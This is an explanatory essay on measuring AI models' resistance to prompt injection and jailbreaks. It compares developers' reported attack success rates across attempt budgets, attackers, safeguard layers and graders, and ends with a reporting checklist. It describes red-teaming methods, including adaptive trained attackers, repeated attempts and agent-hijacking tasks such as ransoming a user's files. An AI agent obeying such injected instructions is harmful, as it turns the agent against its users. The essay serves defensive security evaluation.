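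No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the classifier determined which requests the model answered, and those may have contained easier attacks. The same objection applies to the test with the stronger Shade, where no attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Substitution did not increase the success rate of Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, which succeeded on 0.06% of the requests that went to a substitute and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered. Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, which may be why it did much better against Opus 4.8. The effect of substitution therefore depends on the attacker, and someone testing only the newest model without its classifiers would miss the problem.

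### How much depends on the attacker

The 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding is a good result against the attacker Anthropic used, but it didn't show that coding agents were safe. By May, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version on earlier ones. Within 200 attempts, this version breached 60% of the coding scenarios with the next model, Opus 4.7.

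The effect of changing the attacker is even clearer in screen control, because Anthropic reported results for both attackers against the same model. Against Opus 4.6 with thinking and no safeguards, the old attacker breached no scenarios in 200 attempts, while the new one breached 78.6%. In coding, the stronger Shade raised the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%.

These attackers have considerable advantages. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker may not know the agent's task or safeguards. In the Opus 4.6 screen-control test, the injections were also always discoverable and the scenarios were simplified. Anthropic therefore expects lower success rates in real use. It also notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and no one in these tests tries to detect or block the attacker.

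Opus 4.6 appeared much more secure in the public challenge to the email agent Fiu, which leaked nothing. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differed and most of Fiu's attackers tried only once. But someone who saw only the email result might have thought the model was close to immune, even though a trained attacker could breach most of a set of screen-control scenarios within 200 attempts.

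Letting the model think first can also raise or lower the breach rate. With Opus 4.8 in coding, thinking reduced the share of scenarios breached within 200 attempts from 95.0% to 57.5%. In the browser test, it raised the share breached within ten attempts from 46.5% to 62.8%. A rate measured in one setting is therefore not a reliable estimate for another, even for the same model.

### Results on a fixed set of attacks

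Anthropic compares its models with other companies' models using a set of attacks that Gray Swan developed with the government testers UK AISI and CAISI and several AI developers. Participants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and the set includes only those that worked on several models. The version in the Opus 5 card had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, covering coding, screen control and the use of software tools.

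| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, with a success rate of 16.5% at 15 attempts. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%.

The relative difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller at 15 attempts than at one. Attackers were about 15 times as likely to breach Sol as Opus 5 on a single attempt (though rounding makes that ratio imprecise) and 10 times as likely within 15 attempts. A single attempt against Sol was still more likely to succeed than a series of 15 attempts against Opus 5.

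Gray Swan then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. On the enlarged set, Opus 5 had rates of 0.4% at one attempt and 4.8% at 15, more than twice its earlier rate at 15. The test had changed and now included substitutions by older models, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the model had become less safe. Fable 5.1 had rates of 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at 15.

That 1.0% is an average over very different settings. At 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% in screen control, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Shade's rates in coding were far higher, with the older Shade breaching 77.5% of its scenarios with Fable 5.1 and the stronger one 95%. The scenarios and the number of attempts allowed differed, but the gap is still a strong reason not to treat a fixed set as a measure of what a specialised attacker could do.

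The comparison with other companies' models also has weaknesses. Gray Swan tested them through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Models that contestants had attacked directly would be at a disadvantage, because contestants had written many of the attacks for them. Anthropic left such models out of the September results, but its earlier card included Gemini 3.1 Pro with a warning that that model's figures were not directly comparable.

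In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from an older Gray Swan test, in which attack success rates against Opus 4.5 were 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Anthropic later gave the model's rate at 100 attempts without thinking as 16.5%, after correcting grading errors and excluding direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. Because of these changes, the fall from 63% to 16.5% is almost no evidence about whether the model improved.

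### What other developers publish

OpenAI publishes repeated-attempt results for some jailbreaks, including in its Astra system card, but gives an average per query for prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that the company published one prompt-injection score for the earlier GPT-5.5, which was 0.963 for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. At 3.7% per attempt, ten independent attempts at each goal could achieve from 3.7% to 31% of goals, depending on how much the goals differ in difficulty.

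According to the same comparison, Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but published no success rate, even for one attempt. Anthropic's September results include a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but that figure comes from Gray Swan's test, not from Google.

VentureBeat found one pair of rates from Meta for LlamaFirewall, a set of defences that developers can put around a model, and no results for repeated attempts. On 97 tasks in a public test called AgentDojo, the defences reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. A 90% reduction at one attempt could be much smaller at 200, as it was for Anthropic's coding safeguards. The comparison does not cover xAI.

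| Developer | One-attempt or average rate for prompt injection | Rate for repeated attempts at prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by setting | Yes, at 10, 15, 100 or 200 attempts, depending on the test |
| OpenAI | Yes | None for GPT-5.5 |
| Google (Gemini 3) | None | None |
| Meta (LlamaFirewall) | Yes | None |

Publishing more figures can make a developer look worse. Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser is the success rate of attacks that professionals developed against a closely related model, while OpenAI's 0.963 is a resistance score against known attacks. The two are not directly comparable, though Anthropic's looks much more alarming. VentureBeat counts Anthropic's figure in the company's favour because a buyer can see how the rate changes with setting, safeguards and number of attempts.

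### Bounties and hours of testing

Developers also invite people to attack their systems and report how long the testing lasted. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week prompt-injection bounty that covered Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. Expert testers competed for prizes in 12 scenarios, four each for coding, browser use and tool use, without knowing which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than the older Sonnet 4.6 and comparable models from other companies, but worse than Opus 4.7.

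The bounty measured the success rate over all submitted attempts. Each tester could submit only one successful attack per scenario on each model. Someone who failed 20 times before succeeding would therefore add 20 failures and one success, even if the successful attack then worked every time. The resulting rate is useful for comparing models under the same rules, but it doesn't show how reliably an attack works once someone has found it. Anthropic tested its own models without their product safeguards, so the bounty also provides little evidence about its complete systems.

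The effort needed to find a general bypass of a content filter is often more informative than the success rate per attempt. The published figure for UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards is several months, which is hard to compare with other tests without knowing how many people worked on them and for how many hours.

In an earlier comparison, VentureBeat says that OpenAI's original GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside testers, or roughly 12 hours each. VentureBeat doesn't say what the testers found, so the figures show only how long they tested. If the testers had found no general bypass in 5,000 hours, and the rate of discovery were constant, the rule of three would put that rate at no more than about one per 1,700 hours. A hundred equally skilled attackers could together put in 1,700 hours in about two working days.

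Even that limit would not cover one specialist who spent 5,000 hours on the problem, because he could build on what he had learned.

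## Comparing and reporting single-attempt and repeated-attempt tests

Developers variously report the share of attempts that succeed, the share of scenarios an attacker breaches within 10 or 200 attempts, and the hours testers spent. A buyer choosing between two systems needs to know whether their figures are comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things.

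They illustrate this with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, this is good evidence that the new treatment keeps more people alive. But if the 65% were a two-year rate, the comparison would be invalid, because some of those patients will die in the third year. A bigger trial wouldn't help, since it would only measure the two mismatched rates more precisely. Comparing a success rate at one attempt with a success rate within 100 attempts has the same problem.

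### When two success rates are comparable

In statistics, an *estimand* is the true quantity that a test is meant to estimate. For an attack success rate, the estimand depends on the range of goals, the definition of success, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's resources and the system's settings) and the rule for combining attempts into one result per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison of two tests meaningful only if the estimands are worth comparing and each test measures its own estimand accurately.

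The rule for combining attempts is easy to overlook because researchers use the same name for different rules. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack in a set works. Others use it for the success rate of the best attack in the set. If ten attacks each worked on a different tenth of the goals, the first rule would give 100% and the second 10%.

Tests can have the same estimand even if they send different prompts to each system. A prompt written for one model may fail on another that is just as weak, so it is often fairer to give the same attacker the same budget against each system and let him adapt. An identical procedure can also give misleading results, for example if one developer has trained its model on the test.

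### Extra attempts that look like a better attack

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. Their attack drew 392 answers to each request under various settings, the number used in the earlier example, and counted as successful if any one of those answers succeeded. The rival attack got one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given the rival 392 attempts too, using the successive prompts it produced while searching for its final one.

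They then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra attempts. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of settings, including temperature, and drew 49 answers to each request under each combination, or about 240,000 answers per model. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

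At higher temperatures, success varied differently between requests, but the average did not show this. Many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. With enough attempts, a small chance on each makes at least one success likely, which is also why filter A did so much worse than filter B over many attempts despite having the same average.

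Researchers can make the same mistake when they compare an attack with no attack at all. Chu and colleagues tried 17 attack methods about 50 times each on 160 requests, but sent the unaltered requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded, while the best attack method reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The graders differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent benefit may have come from more tries.

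The ranking of two attacks also reversed when the limit on answers changed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which tested them on 50 goals against a small open model. The first attack succeeded on 32% of goals with one answer per goal, and the second succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five answers per goal, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The second attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change. The researchers did not repeat the runs to measure how much was due to chance.

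### Requests and graders that distort the result

Even with matching budgets, a test can fail to measure what it is meant to. Many of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. The 83% above therefore probably overstates how often the model gave dangerous help.

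The same grader can also have different error rates on different systems. In one of the paper's examples, attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. On one system, it catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. On the other, it catches 76% of breaches and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers, which gives a rate of 46%. A tester who checked only the grader's overall accuracy would miss this difference.

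In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found this with real graders. Eight graders judged the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, and one of the researchers also labelled the answers.

| Grader | Success rate against Llama 2 | Success rate against Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
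| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 appeared safer when graded by the HarmBench classifier, but Llama 2 appeared safer when graded by OpenAI Moderation. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and much of it came from that grader wrongly flagging refusals of requests about weapons. The other six graders put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

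### An invented comparison

Suppose that Developer X reports that 2% of attempts against its system succeed, and Developer Y reports that attackers reached 20% of goals within 50 attempts each. To begin with, assume that both used the same goals, attacker and grader, that X made the same number of attempts at every goal, and that attempts at any one goal are independent. The possible rates are then as follows:

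| | Goals reached with one attempt | Goals reached within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 2% | 2% to 64% |
| Developer Y | 0.45% to 20% | 20% |

Each range extends from the case where all goals are equally hard to the case where attacks always succeed on some goals and never on the rest. Either system could be safer against one attempt or against 50, and the one that is safer against one attempt could be weaker against 50.

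X could settle the 50-attempt comparison from its own records if it had made at least 50 attempts at each goal. Suppose it made exactly 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeded in 100 of the 5,000 attempts. If all the successes were on four goals, attacks succeeded on only 4% of goals within 50 attempts, and X's system did much better than Y's. If every goal was equally hard, about 64 goals would have had at least one success, and Y's system did better. If X had made only ten attempts per goal, it would need to make more or rely on a forecast such as the Beta model.

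If Y recorded which attempt first succeeded at each goal, it can work out its single-attempt rate and the share of goals reached at every budget from 1 to 50. To find the share of all attempts that succeed, Y would ideally have continued after the first success. If it recorded only whether each goal was reached, it would have to run the test again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs they could obtain were not detailed enough.

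X's figure would mean something quite different if its testers had stopped work on each goal after the first success. If they had achieved half the goals on the first attempt and failed all 50 attempts at each of the others, they would have had one success for every 51 attempts. X could then truthfully report that about 2% of attempts succeeded, even though half the goals took only one attempt.

Reanalysis cannot correct for a difference in attackers between two tests. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time in hijacking an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that were not used to design it. If X had used the standard attack and Y the new one, the two developers would need to repeat their tests with the same attacker.

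### A reporting checklist

A report that covers the following points would let a reader make most of these comparisons:

1. **Whether the rate counts attempts or goals.** The same 2% can describe a system that resists nearly every goal or one that fails on half of them, as with Developer X. The report should also give the rule for combining attempts and say whether testers stopped after a success.

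2. **The whole curve over attempts.** Two systems' curves can cross, so a single point may favour either. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the budgets before the test, because a developer who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering point.

3. **The budget in attempts, time and money.** Five attempts by someone typing are not equivalent to five by a program that uses another model to draft and score hundreds of candidates before each one. The number of attempts also says little about whether an ordinary criminal could afford the attack.

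4. **How the attacker made the attempts.** Repeats of one prompt, a static list and an adaptive attack produce different curves. The report should say whether the attacker practised on the goals used in the test, since an attack tuned to those goals may do worse on others.

5. **Which layers were on, and in what order.** A result for the bare model may say little about the product. The order matters because an early layer decides what the later ones see.

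6. **Whether bans and rate limits were active.** Without them, 1,000 attempts measure the filters alone.

7. **How the test scored escalation to a human.** When Yang added GPT-5.5 to three other judges, it seemed to catch 21 harmful actions that they had missed. It had blocked only 13 of these and sent the other 8 for review, but the test had no reviewer.

8. **The exact versions of the grader and the model, with their instructions and cut-offs.** Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field recording which model had replied. A grader's cut-off matters too. With one grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

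9. **False refusals at the same setting.** In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 3.8% of harmful actions and Sonnet 5 missed 17%. But Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 20% of harmless actions, compared with 1% for Sonnet 5. The miss rates alone would make the older model look like a much better judge than many users would find it.

10. **Intervals, with zero reported as "none found within this budget".** The zero breaches in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios with Opus 5 would still allow a breach rate of about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and more attempts or a better attacker might find a breach in the same ones.

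Reporting the curve and the costs separately is more useful than combining success and cost in one number, as some researchers would prefer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that the usual rate gives an attack the same credit whether it succeeds on the first query or only after using its whole budget. It proposes a score in which each success counts for between 0.8 and 1, depending on how many steps it took. But an attack that reached 80% of goals immediately would score 80%, the same as one that reached every goal on the last permitted step, even though these are very different threats.

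A full report takes more work to produce, but much of the extra work is record-keeping. A developer that already makes 200 attempts per goal can publish the results for 1, 10 and 50 attempts without running any more attacks.

### Objections to large attempt budgets

Most people who ask a chatbot for something prohibited probably give up after a refusal or two, so a success rate within 200 attempts can greatly overstate the risk from them. Suppose a system's success rate is 2% at one attempt, 8% within ten and 40% within 200. If 10,000 people each want one prohibited answer, and 9,000 try once, 900 try ten times and 100 try 200 times, about 292 succeed. That is 2.9%, which is much closer to the single-attempt rate than to the 40%.

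The objection is therefore correct about the typical user. But the 100 persistent people, who are 1% of the group, account for 40 of the 292 successes, or 14%. They may also want more dangerous things. A company can weight the curve by how often its users try again, as in this example, but only if it has measured the whole curve.

Single-attempt rates also suit accidental exposure. If an agent reads many web pages and a few contain hostile instructions aimed at no one in particular, the expected number of hijackings is the number of hostile pages multiplied by the average success rate per page. This holds even if some attacks are much stronger than others, as long as the test contains a realistic mix of them. The success rate within 200 attempts would be the wrong measure here, because nobody is trying the same attack on the same agent 200 times.

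A low single-attempt rate can still mean many incidents in a large enough system. With an average success rate of 0.1%, 100,000 hostile pages would cause about 100 hijackings. Reports on accidental exposure should therefore give the number of exposures next to the rate.

The objection that detailed results could help attackers is harder to dismiss. Attackers could use a breakdown by layer or setting to decide where to concentrate, and a curve to decide how long to persist before giving up. For a similar reason, McKenzie and colleagues advise hiding which layer refused a request. But a success rate does not reveal the wording of an attack, and attackers can often find a weak setting by trying several, which buyers and regulators usually cannot do.

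A reasonable compromise would be to publish the curve for the complete system and share the results for each layer confidentially with auditors, governments and large customers. A developer might also delay publishing details of a weakness until it has fixed the problem. Withholding the whole curve seems harder to justify, because the developer could then present a good single-attempt rate as evidence of security against persistent attackers.

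### Choosing a measure for a decision

The best measure depends on who will make the attempts and what a success would cost.

| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent may browse ordinary websites | Average success rate per hostile page, with the expected number of such pages |
| Whether an agent may handle secrets that someone wants to steal | Success rate of an adaptive attacker over the number of attempts he could make before someone stopped him |
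| Which of two models to buy | Both curves, with the same goals and the same attacker |
| Whether to add a layer | Change in the stack's curve at the same rate of false refusals |
| Whether a filter against catastrophic misuse is strong enough | Time and money that experts need to find a general bypass, with and without bans |
| Whether a repair worked | Success rates before and after it, for the old attack and for new variations |

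For catastrophic misuse, the time to a first general bypass is more useful than an average over requests, because an attacker who finds such a bypass can reuse it. The test should run both with and without bans, since an attacker may practise on a similar system where nobody can ban him.

Averages can also combine goals with very different consequences. CAISI tested five hijacking tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% after 25. Neither average is much help in deciding whether to give the agent access to important files, because success on the harmless email raises the average as much as success on the ransom task. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, and notes that a low success rate on a very damaging task can still deserve attention.

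The decision also determines how much precision a test needs. If a company would reject any agent that leaks secrets more than 1% of the time within 100 attempts, a test that finds a rate of 30% can stop early. A result of zero on 50 goals would not justify approving the agent, because the upper confidence limit on the rate would still be about 6%.

### Official guidance on attempt budgets

CAISI gives the most direct advice, which is that a test with several attempts may estimate the risk more realistically than a test with one when attackers can repeat their attempts. It doesn't recommend a specific number of attempts. It used 25 as a demonstration and gives no reason to think that a real attacker would stop there.

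CAISI has since drafted broader voluntary guidance for NIST, its parent agency. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments on the draft, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft covers automated benchmark tests, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results, and CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A separate NIST report recommends statistical models for measuring uncertainty in benchmark results and demonstrates them on 22 language models. Its examples test knowledge and reasoning, and none involve anyone trying to defeat a safeguard.

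The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers but expressly excludes tests of safeguards and adversarial testing, so it sets no attempt budget for them. Some of its general advice still applies, such as using the same scoring rules for every model, checking automated graders against human judgements, and choosing the numbers of questions and trials with statistical power and cost in mind.

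The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to NAAIMES. External validity means that the results hold under real conditions. A test with one attempt per goal would have little external validity if real attackers could make thousands. A regulator could therefore reasonably use this requirement to ask a developer why it chose its number of attempts, though the requirement alone would not make two developers choose the same number.

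Armour standards avoid this problem by fixing the number of shots or making it part of the rating. AI testers could similarly agree to report results at, for example, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and add other attempt counts where a product needs them. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as they are for armour, but buyers would not have to compare one company's rate at 15 attempts with another's at 200.
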